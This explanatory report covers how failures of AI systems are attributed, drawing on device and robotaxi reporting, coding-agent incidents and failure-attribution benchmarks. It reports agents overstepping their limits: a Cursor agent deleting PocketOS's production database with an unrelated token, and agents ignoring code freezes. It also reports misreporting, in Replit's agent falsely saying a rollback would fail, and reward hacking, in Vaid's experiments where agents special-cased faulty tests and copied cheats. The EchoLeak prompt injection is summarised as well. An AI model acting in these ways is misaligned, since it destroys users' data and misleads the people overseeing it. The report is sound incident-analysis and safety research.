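Waymo's published crash rate leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes cases in which a robotaxi swerved or stopped and two other cars collided as a result, even though the software could have contributed to those crashes.

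Crash rates for each software release would help show whether a particular component contributed to crashes. If a company changed only the camera network and crashes per million miles rose on the same roads, the network would be a likely cause. Outsiders would need the miles driven on each release and the version number in each crash report, but companies can keep the version number confidential.

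### How much goes unreported

#### Medical devices

Some reports in the FDA's database describe deaths but were not filed as deaths. *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration* (2021) describes a search of reports from 1991 to 2020 for words suggesting that a patient had died. The search found 290,141 reports, and reporters had filed 151,145 of them as deaths. After reading a sample of the others, the researchers estimated that the patient had died in about 31,552 of the reports not filed as deaths, or 23%.

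The 23% is the share of the selected reports outside the death category that described a death. The share of all the deaths that were misfiled is lower, at 17%. Cardiovascular News' *Device deaths are under reported, says research letter* gives figures for individual products, including 17.5% for the Sapien 3, a replacement heart valve, and 24.7% for the MitraClip, which repairs leaking valves.

The device didn't necessarily cause these deaths, but the mistake matters because the agency routinely reviews every report filed as a death and not every report of an injury or malfunction. If a model missed a tumour and the patient died, a report filed as a malfunction could get much less attention.

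Other events never reach a regulator. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality* cites an estimate that only about 0.5% of adverse events involving devices in Australia are officially reported. Germany recorded about 17 device-related deaths a year between 2005 and 2015. If those were also 0.5% of the total, the true number would be over 3,000 a year. According to the paper, this is too high because people report deaths more often than lesser harms. The same objection applies to any estimate made by dividing a count of AI failures by a general reporting rate.

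Some problems give nobody a reason to file a report. Babic and colleagues imagine software for sorting emergency patients that is so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. The software has failed, but the doctors probably won't think of this as a malfunction, so the database will have no record of the failure.

Late reports also distort the counts by making old problems look new. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a study in which three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of late device reports. One of them, Becton Dickinson, said its reports came from a review of two million service records going back to 2018, not from delays in handling customers' complaints. Anyone counting late reports by the date the FDA received them would see a sudden rise in failures that had happened years earlier. *Thermal products dominate FDA adverse-event reports for electrophysical agents* gives the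 same warning about yearly patterns in the FDA's data.

#### Vehicles

Police never hear about many crashes of human-driven vehicles, especially minor ones. Waymo quotes NHTSA estimates of the share that goes unreported: 32% of injury crashes, and either 60% or about 70% of crashes with only property damage (Waymo gives both figures). An automated vehicle can detect a light scrape with its own sensors, and the federal order has required its operator to report many such scrapes.

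Companies don't always report on time, however. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that it had reported some crashes several months after they happened. Most of those reports were due within one or five days. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. Until the late reports arrived, Tesla's count was too low, so comparing it with another company's would have made Tesla look better than it should have.

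#### Incidents in the news

Databases built from news stories depend on a journalist finding the event. The AI Incident Database has entries for Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, the two patients who sued over TruDi. Lawsuits give journalists names, dates and allegations to follow. The FDA's reports describe at least eight other injured people, but the public versions don't name patients, so those cases are much harder for journalists to report.

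Editors can take years to add even the cases they do record. Ralph's operation was in June 2022, and her entry is Incident 1436. Editors created the record for Incident 1440, the Miami delivery robot, in April 2026, so they probably added Ralph's at about the same time.

#### Estimates from overlapping databases

Researchers in other fields often estimate how much they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 30% of the incidents in the first (60 of 200). If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 150 ÷ 0.3, or 500. The two databases together list 290 of them, so 210 are missing from both.

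The method requires the lists to be independent, and AI incident databases usually aren't. The MIT tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, so comparing the two would reveal nothing about missing incidents. If two databases both rely on the news, the method can estimate only how many incidents the press covered. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and the press covers 250. One database picks up 150 of those and the other 125, with 75 in common. The estimate is 150 × 125 ÷ 75 = 250, which matches the number the press covered but leaves out the other 750.

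Comparing news stories with a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as hospital records or insurance claims, would work better. It could still give a wrong result, because a serious injury is more likely than a minor one to appear in both.

### When some failures are easier to see

Underreporting would distort attribution less if it affected every kind of failure equally. A database that recorded 5% of all hardware faults and 5% of all model errors would undercount both, but the ratio between them would be about right.

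Reporting rates are unlikely to be equal for hardware faults and model errors. Suppose a group of medical devices has 1,000 harmful hardware faults and 1,000 harmful model errors in a year. Staff report 20% of the hardware faults, because a scanner arm that moves on its own is easy to notice. They report only 2% of the model errors, because a patient may go home without anyone noticing that the software missed a tumour. The database receives 200 reports of hardware faults and 20 of model errors, so model errors make up about 9% of the reports even though they were half of the failures.

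Collecting more reports in the same way doesn't make the share more accurate. With ten times as many failures, the database would receive 2,000 and 200 reports, and the share would still be 9%. People would be more confident in this wrong figure because the sample was larger.

The same calculation can also work from the reported share back to the true share. Researchers classified 25 of the 266 events from the FDA's database between 2015 and 2021 as algorithm errors, which is also 9%. The true share this implies depends on how often people report other problems compared with algorithm errors.

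| How often people report other problems | True share of algorithm errors |
|---|---|
| One third as often as algorithm errors | 3% |
| Equally often | 9% |
| Three times as often | 24% |
| Ten times as often | 51% |

Each figure is the ratio of algorithm errors to other events (25 to 241), multiplied by the number in the first column and converted to a share. The calculation is crude because it treats all other problems as equally likely to be reported, and because one mammography machine dominates the sample. But it shows that algorithms could account for 9% of reports whether they caused very few of the failures or about half of them. Determining which is true requires a reporting ratio that the database doesn't contain.

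Model errors can be hard to notice, for example in implanted heart monitors. Medtronic says AI has greatly reduced false alerts from its monitors. Clinics notice false alerts because someone has to check them, but if the software misses an abnormal rhythm, there may be no alert to check. A doctor will learn of the miss only if the patient becomes ill or someone looks at the recording for another reason. Reuters found at least 16 reports of the monitors allegedly missing abnormal rhythms or pauses, but that count is probably a poor guide to how often it happens.

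Some of those 16 may not have been model errors either. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the others to problems with how data were displayed, but declined to explain every case fully. Counts of reports can therefore understate the model's share because of hidden errors or overstate it because of mistaken reports, and there's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

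Even when people report a failure, they may not mention the software. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them, or about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming, but that count leaves out any model errors described only as a wrong result.

### When AI attracts reports

Publicity can push the figures the other way. Suppose two surgical navigation systems each show an instrument in the wrong place 200 times a year, always because of poor calibration. Only the first system's maker advertises it as AI. After a news story about dangerous surgical AI, hospitals report 30% of the first system's errors and 10% of the second's. The FDA receives 60 reports about the first and 20 about the second, although both systems fail equally often and no trained model caused any of the errors.

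Something like this may now happen with TruDi. The law firm Morgan & Morgan has published *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits*, a page inviting people who suffered unexpected harm after a procedure with the system to get in touch. Some of them may have good claims they would never otherwise have pursued, so the publicity could reveal real failures. It could also lead people to suspect the AI when a surgeon's mistake or a badly calibrated instrument caused the harm. The FDA had received the 100 reports before the Reuters story appeared, so the story can't explain them, but it could affect any count that includes later reports.

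For cars, there is better evidence that automation leads to more complete reporting, though because of a legal duty rather than publicity. IIHS examined 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 involving Waymo and other companies. It judged only 22% of them likely to be police-reportable, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would therefore overcount automated crashes by a factor of about four and a half. Many of the extra crashes are trivial. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

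## Which part failed when an AI agent causes damage?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary code connects to tools, so it can take actions as well as produce text. When an agent deletes a company's data, several organisations have usually controlled part of what happened. Each can truthfully point to a part that another controlled, and in the best-known cases most of them have a reasonable argument that the other was partly responsible.

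### The parts of an agent

The model is normally the main learned component of an AI agent, and most of the other parts are text, settings and ordinary code. The scaffold is the code around the model that supplies its instructions and carries out its actions.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces each next step | The company that trained it |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions for every task | The product's maker, though customers often add rules |
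| Scaffold | Assembles the model's input, runs its actions and can block some of them | The product's maker |
| Tools | Let the agent run commands, edit files or browse | The product's maker, the customer or a third party |
| Retrieved data | Files, emails and web pages the agent reads | Whoever wrote them, including strangers |
| Memory | Notes from earlier work | The agent writes them, and the product's maker or the customer stores them |
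| Permissions | Determine which systems the agent can reach | The customer, within the options a service offers |
| Human approval | Pauses the agent until a person agrees | The product's maker builds it, and the customer decides when to use it |
| Outside services | Carry out the agent's requests, such as changes to a database | The company that runs the service |

A fault in any of these parts can look like a fault in the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages. The model's answer may be reasonable for the input it got. The paper also discusses xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which anyone with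 access can edit without retraining the model.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking management software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

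The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway accepted it for everything else too. A single request deleted the volume, which held the production data that customers were using, and the backups seemed to disappear with it.

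The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records and emails. The lasting harm was the disruption, because Railway later recovered all the data, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

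The table applies the but-for test to each part. Crane's account gives no sign that the agent's memory played a role.

| Part | Suppose that | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It stops and asks about the credential | No deletion |
| System prompt and project rules | They explicitly forbid deleting storage | Uncertain |
| Scaffold | It blocks the command | No deletion |
| Tools | The agent can't run arbitrary commands | No deletion, but the agent is much less useful |
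| Retrieved data | The file contains no token | No deletion, unless the agent finds another token |
| Permissions | The token works only for domains | Railway's system refuses the request |
| Human approval | Someone reviews the command first | No deletion, if the reviewer recognises the volume |
| Railway's API | It waits 48 hours before deleting, as Railway's dashboard did | Someone cancels the deletion |
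| Backups | They stay visible and usable | A short outage |

Almost every part passes, because any one of these safeguards would have been enough. But the rows don't all use the same standard. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy a production environment, so that row compares the product with what it was supposed to do. Railway's API had never offered a delay before deletion, so that row describes a missing safeguard rather than a malfunction.

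The system prompt is the hardest part to judge. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user hasn't requested. Git is a program for tracking changes to code. The agent deleted the volume with a web request instead, which broke the spirit of the rule but arguably not its wording. A clearer rule might have helped, although Crane writes that his own project rules also covered the situation.

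Crane calls the agent's reply a confession. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated it afterwards, in answer to a question that assumed it had done wrong. Reasoning the model produced before it sent the request would be better evidence, but Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that led to its actions.

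### Three disputed cases

#### PocketOS, April 2026

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token could access the whole account. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens had made the broadest tokens the easiest to get.

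The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The narrower tokens limit where a request can take effect, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention any limit on which operations they allow. A separate login system for outside apps does have finer permissions. If PocketOS was managing domains for its production service, a token restricted to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. Crane therefore seems to be wrong that tokens can't be restricted to one environment, but he may be right that they can't be restricted to certain operations.

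Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that internet users largely blamed Crane. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API, and Tom's Hardware took Railway's blog post as an apparent admission of some fault. Both sides have interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway was promoting its service to people who use agents.

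#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service that uses an agent to write and host software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that it did work and that Replit "went rogue".

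Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. NDTV reports that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to determine what had happened.

Lemkin and Masad agreed that Replit was at fault, but Lemkin focused on the agent, which he said ignored instructions, whereas Masad mostly repaired the system around it. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollbacks and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. The code freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model, with no lock to enforce it.

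The false statement that the rollback would not work was a second error. Once the rollback had worked, anyone could confirm the error without Replit's logs. If Lemkin had believed the statement and given up, the temporary loss could have become permanent.

#### Amazon, December 2025

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, had an outage in one of the company's 39 regions. Two months later, the Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises the allegation that engineers had let Kiro make changes. TechTarget quoted an anonymous source who said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

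Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual work. It also introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

Amazon did not address whether Kiro had chosen to delete the environment, so both accounts of the December outage could be true. The role may have allowed the deletion, and the agent may have chosen it. But the two sides contradict each other about a second incident. According to The Decoder, several employees told the newspaper that it involved another Amazon agent, while Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Outsiders can't settle either question, because the employees are anonymous, Amazon sells the product under suspicion, and neither side has published logs.

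### Are bad permissions the real cause?

There are good reasons to accept Amazon's argument. A permission limits what an agent can do whatever the model outputs, while Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing". A company can replace a broad access token with a narrow one today, but nobody can guarantee that a model will never misjudge a situation. Narrow permissions also protect against careless employees, stolen passwords and buggy scripts. Restricting permissions is often the best first step toward preventing another deletion.

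That doesn't make them the only cause. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with a person in control, but the but-for test depends on what would have happened if the agent had behaved correctly with the same permissions. In the PocketOS case, the database would have survived.

Abdelwahab makes a similar point in Railway's defence. He writes that a person running a command knows why they are running it, and knows that production and staging are different "even when the API treats them the same". On this view, a competent engineer with the same token would have asked a colleague about the credential. The argument serves Railway's interests, but it fits the facts of the case, since nobody had asked for anything to be deleted.

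It is weak because it compares the agent with an engineer who makes no mistakes. Engineers sometimes delete the wrong database too, so a fair comparison needs error rates. Suppose that engineers with broad access accidentally delete live data once in 100,000 tasks, and agents with the same access do so ten times in 100,000. Replacing the agents with engineers would prevent nine out of ten of these deletions, and giving the agents an access token with narrower permissions might prevent all ten. The agent's judgement and the permissions would both be major causes, and a company could reasonably fix the permissions first.

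How the agent got its access also matters. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". If people knowingly give an agent a powerful role and leave it unsupervised, much of the responsibility is theirs. Nobody at PocketOS gave the agent the token for its task. A human engineer would have had little reason to search unrelated files for a token, so storing it there was probably much less dangerous before an agent could read them. The permissions argument is stronger for Amazon, if the employee is right, than for PocketOS.

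A broken safeguard can also look like a model's failure to follow instructions. Crane describes a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", after which the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. According to Crane, a member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to a critical bug in how the product enforced the limits of its planning mode. That would be a fault in the scaffold, although a better model would presumably have stopped anyway.

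### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for investigating cases like these, based on methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. They sort possible causes into three groups.

*System factors* are the same every time someone uses the agent. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. *Contextual factors* depend on the particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too much access or a web page containing false information. *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. System and contextual factors give rise to these errors, which come last in the chain leading to the harm.

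At PocketOS, the agent made an error of understanding if it mistook a production volume for a staging one, and an error of decision when it deleted the volume instead of asking. It made no error of action, because the deletion request worked as designed. The token's broad permissions were a contextual factor. The guardrail that failed to stop the command was a system factor, as was anything in the model's training that made it more likely to proceed than to ask.

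Training is the hardest of these to investigate. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with complete access to its own system, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" when combined.

The framework's main practical value is that it connects each possible cause to the records that could confirm it.

| Records | What they should include | Question they could answer about PocketOS |
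|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold, with any written reasoning | Did anything in the model's input link the volume to production? |
| System documentation and access | Exact versions, settings, recent changes and, for serious incidents, access to the system itself | Should the guardrail have caught this kind of command? |
| Tool information | What each tool can do, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after | Did Railway's documentation explain what the token allowed? |

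The verdict on the model could depend on how the input identified the volume. If the input identified it only by letters and numbers, nothing there showed that the volume held live data, though the model could still have checked. If the input included the word "production", the model's error was much worse.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the full logs for investigators, but those logs may not be kept for long. When the paper came out, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage.

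If an agent wrongly deletes data, an investigator might rerun it with one part corrected to see whether the deletion happens again. The rerun needs the original random seed as well as the same software, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Without the seed, one rerun that ends safely proves little, and the investigator would have to compare how often the deletion happens over several reruns with and without the correction.

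The paper's case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Using public information, Ezell and colleagues could name a likely factor in each group: the scaffold didn't filter the email, the attacker had planted the instructions, and the model followed them. But they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. Those two failures would probably need different fixes.

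The framework produces hypotheses but doesn't rank them, so two investigators could agree on every factor and still disagree about which one to call the cause. The categories also overlap, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as still in its early stages. They mention one other approach, from 2024, in which language models infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in a fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one.

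### Failures that spread between agents

Each case so far has involved one agent, but companies also run agents in teams whose members read each other's work. An agent in a team may do something it would rarely do alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as an agent.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted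 the code.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate cheat and get the work accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The model weights were the same throughout. Someone who tested the model only on solo work would have concluded that it seldom cheats.

It is harder to say whether the teammate's example was a but-for cause of any single instance of cheating, because some agents would have cheated without it. One of the experiments gives enough information to estimate this.

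| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one | Share of the cheats in the second group due to the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 71% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 90% |

The last column is the difference between the two rates divided by the higher one. This calculation assumes that the example never stopped an agent that would otherwise have cheated. If a gpt-4.1 agent cheated after seeing the example, the example was very probably a but-for cause. For a gpt-5.6-luna agent that cheated, the example was only slightly more likely than not to be a but-for cause.

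The automatic check contributed too. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. An investigator who looked only at accepted work would miss where those 59 agents got the idea.

The choice of model also made a difference. Given the same kind of record and the same rules, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Swapping one component this way, as an accident investigator would want to, shows that the record alone didn't determine the outcome. It doesn't establish a general ranking of models, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

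Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always carry over. Vaid planted the first cheating agent in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of work.

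The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside these experiments, in which a group of agents worked on mathematical proofs. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones.

In such cases, it is difficult to tell whether an agent was influenced to cheat or was already inclined to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a message board, and points out that they probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decided which agents saw a cheat.

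### Model, product or deployer?

Public databases name the parties to an agent incident inconsistently. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page covers the PocketOS deletion as Incident 1469, and the OECD's news monitor covers it in a machine-written entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). For the Replit deletion, the monitor has *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), and the AI Incident Database has Incident 1152.

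| Record | Model | Product | Deployer | Outside service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, AI Incident Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cursor | PocketOS and Crane | Railway's API |
| PocketOS, OECD | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cursor | PocketOS, named only as the victim | None |
| Replit, AI Incident Database | None | Replit's agent | Replit | None |
| Replit, OECD | None | Replit's assistant | Lemkin, named only as the user | None |

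The Replit records don't name the model, so nobody can use them to check whether one model causes trouble in several products. The AI Incident Database also assigns the role of deployer differently from case to case. It lists PocketOS, a customer using another company's agent, as both deployer and victim. Lemkin was also a customer, but the database lists Replit as the deployer in that case. That choice is defensible because Replit hosted the whole service, but a count of incidents by deployer would mix customers with vendors.

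The AI Incident Database's entry on the PocketOS case mentions the broad token and the later recovery of the data. The OECD entry leaves out both the token and Railway, and attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The OECD's entry on the Replit case refers to "permanent data loss", although the rollback worked.

Because both databases rely on news stories, the choice of article can affect which part gets the blame. In September 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* names the product, Claude Code, in its headline. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* instead points to junctions, which are folders that redirect to other folders. A program that deletes a junction carelessly can also delete the files in the folder it redirects to.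 If an editor read only one of these headlines, that could determine whether they recorded a misbehaving product or a technical error that an ordinary script could also make.

Searching by product can return incidents that involve different systems. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists three incidents. In the PocketOS case, Cursor appears as a developer and as an implicated system. In another, it appears as the deployer of a customer support bot that invented a login policy. In the third, a ransomware operator reportedly used Cursor's coding agent to help break into companies, so the agent may have been doing what its user wanted. At least the support bot incident was not a failure of the coding agent, because the bot was a different system.

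## How accurately can automated methods find the failing agent or step?

Failure attribution methods take the trace of a failed run, often by a team of agents, and try to identify the agent that made the decisive mistake and the step at which it happened. When agents fail on their own, the best published methods identify the responsible agent about two-thirds of the time and the exact step between a quarter and just over half of the time. Some methods score much higher on failures that researchers planted, but a crude word-based classifier can do as well on some of these planted failures.

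### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Each run has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

In symbols, let τ be a trace, with Ω(τ) = 1 if the system completed its task and 0 if it failed. Let τ[t] be the trace that results when someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one and lets the system carry on from there. Then:

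C(τ) = {t : Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(τ[t]) = 1}

t* = the smallest t in C(τ)

C(τ) is the set of steps whose individual correction would have been enough to prevent the failure. The decisive step, t*, is the earliest step in C(τ), and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*. In effect, this method applies the but-for test to each step separately and picks the first that passes.

Suppose a user asks a team of four agents how many people attended a festival in 2023. The right answer is 39,000.

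| Step | Agent | What happens | Effect of correcting only this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the Searcher for the festival's daily attendance | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens the 2022 report and passes on 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 | The team answers 39,000 |
| 3 | Coder | Adds the three numbers and gets 36,000 | Nothing to correct |
| 4 | Checker | Approves the total, although the report's title gives the wrong year | The Checker sends the work back, and the team answers 39,000 |
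| 5 | Planner | Submits 36,000 | Nothing to correct |

Here C(τ) = {2, 4}, so step 2 is the decisive error and the Searcher is responsible. The Checker's mistake also passes the but-for test, but it isn't labeled decisive because it came later.

The definition inherits the but-for test's problem with combined faults. If the Coder had also left out one of the three days, correcting only the Searcher or only the Coder would still produce a wrong total. Only the Checker could have corrected the total, by catching both mistakes, so the decisive error would move to step 4 even though the Checker did nothing different. If the team had no Checker, there would be no decisive error.

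Omissions don't fit well either. An agent may fail because it never made a required change to a database, which leaves no wrong action to correct. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) labels such runs with the point where the agent gave up, which is more a convention than a finding about cause.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of giving a log to a language model. In the all-at-once method, they gave the model the whole log and prompted it to identify the failing agent and step. In the step-by-step method, they showed it the log up to step 1, then up to step 2 and so on, prompted it each time to judge whether the newest step was the mistake, and stopped at the first yes. In binary search, they prompted it to choose the half of the log that contained the mistake, discarded the other half, and repeated this until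 one step was left.

On the festival trace, binary search takes three questions: whether the error is in steps 1–3 or 4–5, then whether it is in steps 1–2 or step 3, then whether it is in step 1 or step 2. The step-by-step method takes only two if the model answers both correctly, but the model has to recognise the wrong report before anything has visibly gone wrong, and a false alarm at step 1 would end the search.

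Each method has a weakness that Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, describe. Reading everything at once means finding one step in a log that can run to more than 130. Going step by step hides what happened afterwards, and binary search throws away context that the model may need. They also list the 2025 results for GPT-4o, which did not know the correct answers to the tasks:

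| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Step by step | 32.8% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 15.3% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |

The long logs average 50 steps and come from a hand-designed system. The short logs average 8.7 steps and come from systems that software assembled. Picking a step at random would find the failing one in at least 11% of the short logs, so 16.6% is a poor score.

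Agent accuracy is higher than step accuracy partly because the right agent is easier to identify. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. In the festival example, the Planner acts at steps 1 and 5. A developer who knows only that the Planner was at fault still has to find out whether the mistake was in the planning or the submission.

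### Learning from reruns and planted faults

Experts need a long time to label a trace, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the labelling in *AgenTracer*, using two techniques to produce more than 2,000 labelled failures.

One method is counterfactual replay. A language model, given the correct answer and any error messages, goes through a failed run from the beginning. At each step it proposes a small correction that doesn't give away the solution, and the system reruns everything after that step. The method treats the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive error.

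The other technique is to insert a fault deliberately. The researchers take a successful run, corrupt one step and let the system continue. If the run then fails, they already know which step to label.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on these examples. Half of its reward was for naming the right agent and half for getting close to the right step. A guess one step away earned 61% of the credit for the step, and a guess two steps away earned 14%.

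Training greatly improved the small model's accuracy. Without the correct answers to the tasks, it found the exact step in 20.7% of the long Who&When logs and 37.3% of the short ones, up from 3.5% and 5.6%. Its reported lead over bigger models is less certain, because Claude Sonnet 4 found the step in only one fewer of the 58 long logs (19.0%) and did slightly better on the short ones (38.8%).

The diagnoses also seem useful. When agent systems received them and tried again, their performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%, whereas an older self-correction method often made results worse. For a developer, this improvement is probably better evidence than a match with an annotator's label.

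Counterfactual replay, however, labels a failed run only if a single correction would have fixed it, and runs without a label don't enter the training data. Failures that needed two corrections may be among the hardest to diagnose, but they are missing from that part of the collection.

It also relies on single reruns, which can succeed or fail by chance. Suppose the festival team, rerun from step 2, opens the right report three times in ten without a correction and eight times in ten with one. The correction has raised the success rate by 50 percentage points, which is much stronger evidence than one successful rerun.

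*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. It resamples a step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. It has a separate calculation for steps that interact. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares each changed action with a placebo, a rerun that keeps the original action.

### Narrowing the search

In a 2026 AAAI paper, Sun and colleagues tried to improve accuracy without training a model. Their method flags up to five suspicious steps in a long log, or up to three in a short one, then gives the model the flagged log and asks it to choose the decisive error. The best version looks for steps where an agent exceeds its role, for example by ending a task that only the Planner may end, or keeps repeating a command.

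With GPT-4o, this raised step accuracy to 27.8% on the long logs and 33.3% on the short ones. (The comparison on long logs is slightly loose, because they used 54 of them and the earlier percentages fit a set of about 58.)

Sun and colleagues also ran a control in which the flagged steps were random. On long logs, accuracy with random flags was 14.8%, so choosing the steps carefully clearly helped. On short logs it was 31.7%, which is only two fewer logs than the best version got right. They suggest that a few random steps from a short log easily include the right one, but three steps out of eight or nine should include it only a little over a third of the time. The model would then have to pick the right step almost every time to reach 31.7%, so something else about the two-stage prompt probably helped as well.

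### What fuller traces add

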